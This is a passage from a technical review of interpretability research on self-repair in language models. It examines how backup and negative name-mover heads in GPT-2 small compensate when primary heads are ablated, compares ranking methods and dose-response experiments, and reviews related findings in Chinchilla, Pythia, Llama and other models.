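AtP*'s AUC of 0.665 is the best among methods that estimate each head's importance in the intact model. Two other ways of ranking heads in the intact model do much better. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name gives 0.96. An experimenter who knows the primary heads, or knows that name movers attend to the answer, can therefore spot the backups easily.

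Part of this success comes from the backups' position in the model. All eight are in layers 9 to 11, the last three layers, which contain name movers or follow them, so any score that favours late layers will have some success. Gong and colleagues repeated the rankings using only candidates from these layers.

| Ranking | All candidates | Layers 9 to 11 only |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.909 |
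| Change in direct effect | 0.971 | 0.887 |
| Attention to the correct name | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Output size varying with the name movers | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| AtP* | 0.665 | 0.739 |

Conditional co-ablation loses much less of its accuracy than the two measurements of the intact model do. The change in direct effect gives the best ranking overall, but the experimenter must specify which answers to compare. It is also close to the method Wang and colleagues used to choose the backups, so it has an advantage in recovering their list. Its overall score is 0.971, compared with 0.941 for conditional co-ablation, which is a small gap for a test with eight positive cases. The 95% interval for conditional co-ablation runs from 0.885 to 0.986.

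Heads that are active together may still contribute little to the behaviour. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tended to focus their attention on the same prompts, then ablated each group and compared the damage with that from random groups. In the language model OLMo 1B, ablating one group of five heads raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random groups from the same layer. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, the best group stood out clearly from chance, but ablating it improved the model's predictions. Xu concludes that such groups are hypotheses that need to be tested by ablation.

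Attention in the intact model can also suggest candidates, but ablation is needed to test whether they respond. Head 10.6 is a good candidate because it places 29% of its attention on the correct name in the intact model. When the name movers are ablated, its direct effect on the logit difference rises from 0.07 to 0.21.

### From a ranking to a list of candidates

Of the eight documented backup heads, four rank in the top eight, five in the top 15, and six in the top 20. Twenty heads chosen at random would include about one. The ranking greatly shortens the search, but testing only the top 20 would miss two of the backups.

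Ranking heads by the ratio of the two effects does better on this list than ranking them by the difference, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top 20. However, the two rankings were not statistically distinguishable. Gong and colleagues prefer the difference because a ratio becomes unstable when a head has almost no effect in the intact model, as one expects of a dormant backup.

Heads outside the 2022 list may still be backups, since that list used an arbitrary threshold. Gong and colleagues chose five likely backups using only measurements of the intact model. Conditional co-ablation identified these five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating each head in the intact model. This makes it less likely that the method succeeds only because it resembles the procedure behind the original labels. However, both sets of heads come from one circuit in one model.

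The method does not identify the primary heads, so the experimenter must supply them. The set doesn't have to be complete. Using only the name mover with the largest ablation effect gave an AUC of 0.94, and using the top two gave 0.97. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out primary ones.

### Testing whether the circuit is complete

A circuit that includes the backups should react to losing the name movers in the same way as the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed this kind of test, which Gong and colleagues applied to the heads they had found:

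1. Keep only the heads in the circuit C, replace the outputs of all other heads with their averages, and measure the logit difference.
2. Remove the name movers as well and measure it again. Call the drop r(C).
3. Measure the corresponding drop in the full model, r(full).
4. Calculate the incompleteness as the absolute value of r(full) − r(C).

An incompleteness of zero means that the circuit loses exactly as much as the full model, on average over the prompts.

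| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.474 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.499 |
| With the top eight from conditional co-ablation | 0.236 |
| With the eight most important heads after ablation | 0.181 |
| With the top eight from AtP* | 0.309 |
| Documented circuit | 0.300 |

Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation halves the incompleteness, from 0.474 to 0.236, while adding random heads doesn't help. But this test is a poor way to identify backup heads, because several combinations of heads can produce the right average drop for different reasons. The heads that are most important after the ablation give the best result, even though only one of them is a documented backup and freezing them barely affects the behaviour. The AtP* set contains no documented backups but does about as well as the documented circuit.

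Ablating everything outside the circuit also changes how the remaining heads work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 118 heads outside the 26-head name-completion circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. A circuit's reaction to losing its name movers therefore depends partly on whether the other heads are present.

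As a second check, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with each selected set of eight heads and compared the logit differences, prompt by prompt, with those from removing the name movers and the documented backups. The average gap was 0.99 for the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random sets and 2.70 for AtP*.

The error of 0.99, which they call a close match, seems large. Removing the documented backups after the name movers lowers the average logit difference by 1.02. If these figures come from the same prompts, removing no further heads would give an error of at least 1.02, so removing the selected heads is barely better than removing none. The match in output probabilities is more convincing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, was 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

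### What growth in importance can miss

Conditional co-ablation gives the backup head in the proof a positive score even though that head's output never changes. A positive score therefore doesn't show that a candidate responds to the ablation. To establish that, the experimenter needs to compare the candidate's output in the intact and ablated runs.

The score also has no direction, because E is a squared quantity. A head can rank high whether removing it weakens or strengthens the preference for "Mary". Most of what the score measures has little to do with the two names. For each of the eight documented backups, the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" accounted for less than 1% of the measured effect. A high score identifies a head that has more influence on the model's output after the ablation, but the experimenter must still check whether that head supports the behaviour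 under study.

Conditional co-ablation can miss backups that cover for one another, because they form another OR gate, one level below the first. In the earlier toy model with two backups, once a is ablated, ablating b₁ has no effect because b₂ takes over, and ablating b₂ has no effect because b₁ is already compensating for a. Ablating either backup alone also has no effect when a is intact, so both get a score of zero.

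One solution is to ablate candidates in pairs after removing the primary heads. The 141 candidates in GPT-2 small form 9,870 pairs, about 35 times the 283 evaluations needed for the original ranking of single heads. Restricting the search to the 23 candidates in layers 10 and 11 leaves only 253 pairs. This search would cover all the heads whose outputs can change when the name movers are ablated, but it would miss groups of three or more that compensate for one another.

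## Do backup heads switch on, or does ablation release an existing opposition?

Freezing a backup head shows whether its changed output preserves the preference for "Mary", but not why the output changed. The head may have been inactive until the name movers' signal disappeared, or the name movers may have been suppressing it all along. The results of a full ablation fit both explanations, so distinguishing them requires weakening the name movers gradually.

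### Two responses with the same endpoints

Suppose we can vary the strength s of the name movers from 1 in the intact model to 0 after ablation. A recruited head adds nothing to the logit difference until s falls below 0.3, and then it adds 0.4. A released head adds 0.4 × (1 − s) at every strength.

| Strength of the name movers | Recruited head adds | Released head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
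| 0.75 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Comparing only the intact and ablated runs shows a rise from 0 to 0.4 for either head, and freezing either head at 0 removes that 0.4. The earlier toy backup, b = max(0, 1 − a), is a released head, even though it looks like an emergency replacement, because its output rises steadily as a falls from 1 to 0.

In the intact model, a released head can be inactive, support the right answer, or oppose it. A head that adds 0.5 − 0.3s to the logit difference supports "Mary" by 0.2 in the intact model and by 0.5 after the ablation. A head that adds 0.1 − 0.6s lowers the logit difference by 0.5 in the intact model and raises it by 0.1 after the ablation. The name movers lower both heads' contributions in the intact model, but only the second head opposes "Mary" there.

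### Copy suppression

The clearest case of release is head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues call its behavior copy suppression. When earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

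They checked the head's weights for both halves of this behaviour. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most. To test attention, they gave the head a query made from a token's unembedding vector, the direction in which components write to predict that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the key that best matched this query was the token's own. When they removed everything the head does on ordinary web text except these two operations, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

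In the name-completion task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues tested this link by replacing the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with the name movers' output from a three-name sentence. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John". Their attention to the two names differed by 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

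Ablating the name movers therefore leaves these two heads with little to suppress. Their weaker suppression accounts for the 39% of self-repair in the earlier estimate. Both heads apply the same rule before and after the ablation, and only their input changes, so neither has to detect damage or start a new task.

The two negative heads also interact. When head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, it leaves less of a prediction for head 11.10 to suppress. Ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more, and this increase accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss.

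### How the name movers hold back the backup heads

Backup heads respond in the opposite direction, attending less to a name that the name movers have already written. McDougall and colleagues found evidence for this in the weights. For each of 141 names, they ranked all 141 by how strongly copying them would draw a later head's attention to that name, then noted where the name itself ranked. A median rank of 1 means copying a name draws the later head to it, 141 means copying it drives the head away, and a head with no such preference would be near 71.

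The two name movers in layer 9 each had a median rank of 1 with both negative name movers. With five of the six documented backups in layers 10 and 11, their median ranks were between 86 and 141. With the sixth, head 11.9, the median rank was 106 for one name mover and 39 for the other.

They also patched the queries directly. They copied the residual stream just before a later head, added a multiple of head 9.9's output to the copy, and used the copy to recompute only that head's query. The larger the multiple, the more the negative heads attended to "Mary". This also happened when they added only the part of 9.9's output along the unembedding vector for "Mary", and when they froze the LayerNorm scale.

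If the backups respond to the prediction of "Mary", adding more of the same part should make them attend less to "Mary", but their attention did not consistently fall. Likewise, removing that part from the queries in the earlier experiment barely changed most backups' direct effects. Something else in the name movers' output must suppress the backups, but McDougall and colleagues could not identify it. Even for head 10.7, this unidentified part contributed slightly more than the prediction to the preference for attending to "Mary".

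The query experiment is some evidence for release in the negative heads, because their attention followed the amount of signal. But it measured only attention, not how much each head contributed to the answer as the name movers weakened.

### A dose scale for the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues claim that self-repair comes from fixed couplings that are active before any ablation. They test this by varying the primary signal continuously and checking whether later components respond in proportion.

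The scale uses pairs of prompts that differ only in which name goes where. If the right answer is "Mary" on one prompt, it is "John" on the other. For a given component, let m be the average of its outputs on the two prompts, and let Δ be its output on the other prompt minus its output on the current one. The experimenter then sets the component to

output at dose λ = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Suppose one number in head 9.9's output is 5 on the "Mary" prompt and 1 on the "John" prompt. Then m is 3 and Δ is −4, which gives these values on the "Mary" prompt:

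| Dose | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 | Normal output |
| +0.5 | 4 | Weakened preference for "Mary" |
| 0 | 3 | Midpoint, favouring neither name |
| −0.5 | 2 | Weak preference for "John" |
| −1 | 1 | Output from the "John" prompt |

An ordinary ablation that replaces the output with a value v also has a dose on this scale, 2(m − v)/Δ. In this example, zero ablation has a dose of 2 × 3/(−4) = −1.5, so it removes the preference for "Mary" and pushes the output past its value on the "John" prompt. For heads 9.6 and 9.9, the median dose of mean ablation is very close to 0, but the dose falls outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of the prompt pairs for 9.6 and 8% for 9.9.

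### Measuring a later head inside the altered model

At each dose, the experimenter has to measure how much a later head supports the right answer while the name movers are altered. Ahmad and colleagues do this by placing one patch inside another:

1. Run the "Mary" prompt with the name movers at the chosen dose and record the logit difference.
2. Run the "John" prompt with the name movers at the same dose, calculated from that prompt's point of view. Save the later head's output.
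3. Run the "Mary" prompt again with the name movers at the same dose as in step 1, but give the later head its output from step 2. Let everything after it recompute.
4. Subtract the logit difference in step 3 from that in step 1.

The result, E, is the later head's contribution at that dose. It is positive if the head supports "Mary" in the altered model and negative if it opposes "Mary". The name movers have the same outputs in steps 1 and 3, so subtracting cancels the direct damage from altering them. Unlike a direct effect, E includes how components after the head react.

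The experimenter repeats this at several doses and fits a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

The constant, own, is what the head contributes at dose 0, when the name movers favour neither name. The slope, γ, measures how the contribution changes with the name movers' signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. They fit a separate constant for each of the two answers but one slope for both.

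For example, a head with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.6 contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 0.1 at the midpoint and 0.7 after a full swap. A recruited head's contribution would stay level as the dose fell and then jump, so a straight line would fit it poorly.

### The slopes of ten heads in GPT-2 small

In the name-completion circuit, Ahmad and colleagues varied heads 9.6 and 9.9 together on 300 pairs of prompts. Ten of the heads they tested come after these two. They counted a head as following the law if its slope differed from zero after a correction for multiple tests and any curvature was smaller than the slope. Seven heads met both conditions, all with negative slopes.

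The last column repeats the median ranks that McDougall and colleagues calculated from the weights, one for each name mover in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Slope (standard error) | Follows the law | Median ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 (0.021) | Yes | 1, 1 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 (0.010) | Yes | 141, 141 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 (0.006) | Yes | 139, 138 |
| 11.6 | Backup, but not on the 2022 list | −0.058 (0.005) | Yes | 138, 138 |
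| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 (0.012) | Yes | 112, 140 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 (0.025) | No | 1, 1 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 (0.002) | Yes | 39, 106 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 (0.007) | Yes | 138, 136 |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 (0.007) | No | 114, 134 |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 (0.006) | No | 86, 128 |

Lowering the dose from +1 to 0 raises a head's contribution by the size of its negative slope. Head 10.7 gains 0.886, while the six documented backups together gain about 0.26. These contributions include later reactions, so their sum is only a rough total, but head 10.7 clearly dominates the response. It isn't a backup head by the definition used here, because it has a large effect in the intact model.

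The heads that follow the law are less clearly separated from those that fail it than the table suggests. Head 10.10 passes and head 10.6 does not, but their slopes differ by only about half a standard error. The results are good evidence for a coupling in heads 10.7, 11.2 and 10.2, but much weaker evidence that 10.10 behaves differently from 10.6.

The name movers should drive heads 11.2, 10.2 and 11.6 away from a copied name most strongly, and these heads also have the largest slopes among the backups. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar relationship with a different calculation. They measured how closely the name movers' write direction matches the directions that each later head reads. The rank correlation between this match and the size of the slope was 0.82 for the query weights. It was about −0.25 for the key and value weights, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten heads.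 The name movers therefore seem to affect the later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend.

Head 11.10 fails the test because its response is curved. It reads the name movers' signal largely through head 10.7, which also changes. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 together with the name movers, a straight line explained 97% of the variation, up from 41%, and the line was almost four times as steep.

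The slopes in the table may not come from the exact four-step procedure. A caption attributes them to a "clean-reference ladder", which suggests that step 2 used the unaltered model. Only one of the two outputs being compared would then change with the dose, which would halve the slope in a linear system. This would explain why head 11.10 has a slope of −0.035 in the main results but −0.070 in the analysis of its curvature. All ten heads, including 10.1 and 10.6, passed when tested with the convention from the main experiments on larger models, so the failure of those two heads here is not reliable evidence that they have no coupling.

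### Why head 10.6 rises after ablation but has almost no slope

Head 10.6's direct effect rose by 0.14 when Gong and colleagues set the three name movers to zero. Its slope of −0.012 predicts a gain of 0.012 at the midpoint and 0.024 after a full swap. Even a slope of about −0.026, the steep end of the 95% interval, predicts a gain of only 0.05 after a full swap.

Gong and colleagues ablated head 10.0 as well as 9.6 and 9.9, but the extra head can't explain the gap because it is in the same layer as 10.6 and so can't affect it.

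Gong and colleagues also used a different measure from Ahmad and colleagues. Gong and colleagues recorded the direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues let later components react, so head 11.10 could have cancelled part of 10.6's extra support. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues also let later components react, and they found that 10.6's effect grew by 0.10 after they ablated the name movers. The choice of measure therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap.

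The size of the intervention is also an unlikely explanation. Ahmad and colleagues extended the scale to −7, far beyond a full swap, and head 10.6 still followed the same nearly flat line.

The most plausible explanation is that the two interventions remove different information. Swapping changes which name the name movers copy, but they still copy a name. At the midpoint, their output is half of what they write for "Mary" and half of what they write for "John". Zero ablation removes their whole output, including whatever is the same for both names. If head 10.6 responds to this shared part, zero ablation will release it and swapping will not. The finding that most backups respond to something other than the prediction of "Mary" fits this explanation, but nobody appears to have tested it.

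To test whether ablation recruits head 10.6 or releases an existing opposition, an experimenter could scale the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 towards zero in small steps, with the LayerNorm scales fixed, and record head 10.6's contribution at each step. A steady rise would suggest that the shared part had been suppressing the head all along, while a sudden rise would be evidence of recruitment. The experiment with swapped names can't distinguish between these explanations for a head that barely responds to the swap.

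### What the straight lines leave open

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked its predictions at +0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 0.23 standard errors. Only two of the 40 predictions missed by more than two standard errors, both for head 10.7 at −0.5.

These results count against a sudden switch at one strength, but a gentle curve could also pass close to all five points. The doses of +0.5 and −0.5 lie between those used for fitting, so predicting the responses there is interpolation. Between −1 and −7, eight of the ten heads departed from their lines. In the larger models, a quadratic curve predicted responses at the held-out doses better than a straight line did, although the curvature was small.

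The intact run also carries more than a third of the weight in the fits for the ten heads. Without it, two heads no longer pass, while head 8.10 begins to pass even though it comes before the name movers and can't respond to them. The group of seven passing heads is therefore less stable than it might seem from the count alone.

Averaging over prompts can also make a switch look like a gradual response. Suppose a head adds either 0 or 0.4, but the strength at which it switches on varies evenly from 1 to 0 across prompts. At half strength, it has switched on for half of the prompts, so it adds 0.2 on average, and at a strength of 0.25 it adds 0.3. These averages match the released head's values in the first table, even though no single prompt shows a gradual response. Plotting each prompt separately would reveal the jumps.

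Whether the heads switch on or are released does not affect whether they work as backups. In the freezing test, the documented backups' response preserved 0.57 of the logit difference, and that figure holds under either explanation. The definition of a backup requires only that a head matter little in the intact run and support "Mary" after the ablation, and a head that the name movers suppress almost completely would meet both conditions.

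"Existing opposition" also describes some heads better than others. In the intact model, head 11.2 mainly raises the logit of "John", so reducing its opposition helps "Mary", the right answer. Heads 10.6 and 10.10 already support "Mary" before the ablation. If the name movers limit that support, they are damping heads that help, so these heads have no opposition to release.

### One mechanism or several

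Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism or follow simple rules. They saw it vary widely between tokens, and they traced part of the self-repair to LayerNorm and individual MLP neurons. Ahmad and colleagues argue that fixed couplings could produce the same variation, because an ordinary ablation perturbs the model by a different amount on every prompt.

The two accounts have much in common for the neurons that Rushing and Nanda studied. Many of these neurons act like the eraser in the earlier toy model, and Rushing and Nanda call the weakening of this opposition after an ablation "anti-erasure". Ahmad and colleagues would call such a neuron a counterweight. Copy suppression works similarly, but it reduces the opposition by redirecting attention.

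A few such neurons can have large effects. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer barely changed, while the other 40% made small changes that largely cancelled but whose absolute values added up to a substantial amount.

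Different doses don't explain all of this. The neurons that compensated most differed from one text to another, which suggests that the couplings themselves depend on context. A fixed slope on sentences with one structure doesn't imply the same slope on ordinary text. Rescaling by LayerNorm is a separate cause. A single linear law may describe head 10.7 well, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to all self-repair.

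### Why training might produce self-repair

Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because self-repair also occurs in the Pythia models, which were trained without it. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in those models too, in a weaker form. Without dropout, no head is ever missing during training, so training can't directly reward another head for replacing it. Self-repair in these models is more likely a side effect of something that helps the intact model.

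Like Wang and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues suggest that copy suppression prevents overconfidence. Consistent with this, removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. The head may also correct earlier heads that copy words too readily, as in "All's fair in love and love".

A third possible reason for negative heads applies only to models that use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, as GPT-2 small does. Sharing the matrix gives these models a tendency to repeat the current token, which a negative head could counteract. This can't be the only reason, because the Pythia models also have negative heads but use separate matrices. McDougall and colleagues present all three ideas as speculation, and note that what a head does after training may differ from the reason it first formed.

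Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation for backup heads. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer that each layer refines. Several heads may be able to copy the right name. The earliest one copies it and writes a signal that it has done so, which suppresses the later heads. If an experimenter ablates the earliest head, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name instead. The hypothesis fits either recruitment or release, depending on whether the later head responds to the signal abruptly or gradually.

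Three observations support the view that ablation releases an existing opposition. On ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation, so they already have the ability. They also begin copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, although this bypasses every component in between, a much more drastic change than ablating three heads. Finally, when Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to its own input, some heads contributed less, as if the added output signalled that the task was already done. For one head in GPT-2 medium, the reduction grew with the amount added (one, three and five times its output), which looks more like gradual damping than a switch.

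Other heads contributed more in response to their own output. Induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token also don't seem to have backups, though this is an informal observation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be too basic, or require too many resources, for several layers to share. If so, the hypothesis would explain self-repair only for shared tasks.

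## Do the findings hold beyond one task in GPT-2 small?

Self-repair can occur in a model without attention heads doing the work, and heads can do the work without being the same heads on every prompt. Three claims therefore need separate evidence:

- Self-repair occurs.
- Particular attention heads carry the repair.
- Those heads form a stable backup circuit that takes over on different prompts and tasks.

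| Study | Does self-repair occur? | Do particular heads carry it? | Is the set of heads stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Measured on factual prompts | Not tested, because they ablated whole layers | Left open |
| Rushing and Nanda | Measured on ordinary text | Traced part of the repair to neurons | Neurons differed between prompts |
| Gong and colleagues | Measured in GPT-2 small | Tested by freezing, in GPT-2 small | Tested across wordings, with indirect tests in other models |
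| Ahmad and colleagues | Measured how later parts respond, not the total repair | Traced responses to neurons and parts of heads | One task in each of four larger models |

### Self-repair in other models

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. Their 1,209 prompts were factual statements from the Counterfact dataset with the last part left off. For example, the model should complete "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball".

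For each prompt, they measured the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP on the logit of the model's top prediction. They then resample-ablated one whole attention layer, using 15 replacements for each prompt, and measured all the direct effects again. Compensation is the sum of the changes in later layers.

For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would have done. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other later attention layers barely changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those cut off.

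They also fitted a line for each layer, predicting the compensation on a prompt from the ablated layer's direct effect. After layer 13, every slope was below 1, so the repair was incomplete. In the middle layers, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The line fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the repair was, not how complete. If later layers always restored exactly half of the loss, the line would explain all of the variance with a slope of only 0.5.

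The relationship was weak in the early and last layers. Early layers influence the output through later layers, so they have almost no direct effect to replace. The last layers have little after them that could compensate.

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and Rushing and Nanda expected cleaner results from ablating single heads. They ablated heads one at a time on ordinary text from The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. They tested several Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most of the Pythia and GPT-2 experiments and fewer for Llama.

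Self-repair appeared in many later heads in all three families, so it is not limited to name completion or factual recall. But the results were no cleaner than those for whole layers. Repair varied too much between heads to fit a general rule, such as 70% for every late head. Most ablations still left a small but noticeable loss.

### How much of the repair do heads carry?

In the Chinchilla model, much of the compensation called the Hydra effect came from MLPs rather than from attention heads replacing one another. Changes in later attention layers mattered more after ablations in earlier layers, but by layer 22 the MLPs' response predicted the compensation considerably better. After ablation at layer 23, where the compensation was most predictable, later attention heads contributed almost nothing. Almost all of the response came from MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the top prediction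 and now lowered it less.

The 70% figure also combines both kinds of response. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to estimate how much backups replace, but part of it comes from MLPs that stopped lowering the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues didn't freeze the later attention layers, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the top prediction's logit depended on those layers' response.

Rushing and Nanda traced some of the MLPs' repair to individual neurons. Often these neurons lowered the correct token's logit, but by less after the ablation. In their experiment on Pythia-160M, the last MLP as a whole almost always raised that logit, so an experimenter who recorded only the MLP's total output could easily miss the neurons that lowered it.

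In Pythia and GPT-2 small, the neurons that repaired the most typically opposed the correct token in the intact run, but in Llama-7B, the largest model, only the top neuron typically did. Much of the other neurons' repair in Llama-7B therefore probably came from added support for the correct token. In either case, searching only for backup heads would miss the neurons' repair.

The 2026 experiments by Ahmad and colleagues also point to neurons. The researchers gave short factual statements to four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and asked whether each statement was true or false. For every true statement, they made a false one by changing a single attribute, such as the sport a person plays. For each model, they kept only the pairs it classified correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs in the main experiments.

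In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. These core neurons play the same role as the name movers in GPT-2 small. The researchers then looked for later components, which they call directions, whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsehood. Each direction is either a single neuron or one part of an attention head's output.

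When the researchers moved the core neurons towards their values for the opposite answer, 68 of the 81 later directions followed the linear law. Of these, 52 (about 64% of all the directions tested) compensated by supporting the right verdict more or opposing it less. The other 16 moved with the core neurons and made the loss worse. The proportion that compensated may not hold for the models' other components, because the researchers chose the directions by the words they affect.

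For Llama-3-8B, the researchers list 14 directions besides the core neuron, of which nine are MLP neurons and five are parts of three attention heads. A test limited to whole heads would miss most of these candidates, and two parts of a head that respond in opposite ways could cancel out in its total output.

The study measures how each direction's contribution changes, but not whether these changes preserve the verdict. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the core neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement lowered the total preference for the right verdict across true and false statements from 7.78 to 3.67, so the model still favoured the right answers on average. An experimenter could freeze all the compensating directions together and repeat the swap to find out how much of the remaining 3.67 depends on compensation.

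### Do the same heads take over elsewhere?

If a backup circuit is stable, the circuit found on one set of prompts should preserve the behaviour on another. Gong and colleagues tested part of this in GPT-2 small with four sets of primary heads, including the name movers. They compared how much each remaining head grew in importance on one set of prompts with how much it repaired in the freezing test on another.

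| Primary heads | Behaviour | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Name completion | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | Continuing a repeated sequence | 0.193 |
| Heads that influence the name movers' queries | Name completion | 0.066 |
| Heads that detect repeated tokens | Continuing a repeated sequence | 0.030 |

Each figure is an average over three prompt forms, for twelve tests in total. The correlation was positive in eleven of them, but averaged only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). At that average, one ranking accounts for about 1.5% of the variance in the other. This is evidence of a weak general tendency, but the correlation is far too small to identify the heads that carry out the repair in a new case.

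For the name movers, some of the weakness comes from the many earlier heads, which can't respond to an ablation that happens after them. This explains less of the weakness for the other three sets, which act earlier in the model and have more heads after them. A better explanation may be that growth in a head's importance doesn't show whether the head is offsetting the ablation or making its effect worse.

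The twelve tests also provide less evidence than twelve independent tests would, because the three prompt forms for each set involve the same model and the same kind of head, and one of the four sets is the original name movers. To account for this, Gong and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the sets of heads first and then the prompt forms within each set.

Their other test used eight models besides GPT-2, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. The task was to continue repeated sequences of tokens, which relies on induction heads. The procedure was the same for every model:

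1. Use 32 sequences to find the four strongest induction heads, and treat them as the primary heads.
2. Use 16 other sequences to select ten more heads by conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by their growth in importance.
3. On 64 new sequences, ablate the primary heads and the ten selected heads together. Measure how much the log-probability of the correct token falls.
4. Divide this drop by the average drop when ten random heads replace the selected ones.

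A result of 1 means that ablating the selected heads did no more damage than ablating random heads. The table compares conditional co-ablation with three ways of choosing the ten heads that don't ablate the primary heads first. The last column uses the next-strongest induction heads.

| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Ablating each head | AtP* | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
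| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random heads in all eight models, but it beat the next induction heads in only five. It also beat ablating each head in the intact model in only five, and in one of those by just 0.01. Its average over the six model families was 6.70, slightly below the 6.86 for AtP*.

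That average depends heavily on Qwen. Without it, conditional co-ablation averages 3.55, compared with 3.77 for the next induction heads and 4.41 for ablating each head in the intact model. Measuring growth had a clear advantage in GPT-2 small, but that advantage largely disappears in the test on other models.

The tests also measure different things. Ablating the ten heads shows that the damaged model relies on them, but they may have been just as important before the primary heads were removed. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues froze the heads that mattered most after the ablation and found that they accounted for almost none of the repair. The eight-model comparison doesn't include a freezing test or a ranking by importance after the ablation alone, so it can't distinguish backup heads from induction heads that always work in parallel.

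The results don't contradict Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that induction heads seem to lack self-repair. Checking it would require comparing the loss from ablating the four primary heads with their direct effect, then freezing the later heads.

Evidence that the same components respond across tasks is even scarcer. McGrath and colleagues listed this as an open question for attention heads in 2023. For neurons, Rushing and Nanda saw variation between prompts in Pythia-160M, which counts against a fixed set of responding neurons. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that the same directions also responded when they disturbed the models in an unrelated way, by training a small change to the weights' singular values. That suggests the response isn't specific to one kind of intervention, but both tests used the same task.

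A direct test would use the same primary heads on a different task. For example, an experimenter could look for another kind of text on which heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the answer, ablate those heads on that text, and freeze the backups identified from name completion. If freezing the backups caused no larger a loss than freezing other late heads, the backup circuit would be specific to name completion.

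### Opposition that develops during training

If some self-repair happens because ablation stops one component from opposing another, that opposition should be visible in models before ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar between neighbouring layers. They measured the cosine similarity between what each layer and the next add to the residual stream, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average similarity was about −0.2, so on average each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added.

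Changing the strength of a layer's contribution made the next layer adjust its correction roughly in proportion. Ablating the earlier layer would therefore also remove part of the correction, which could count as self-repair even though no backup had taken over.

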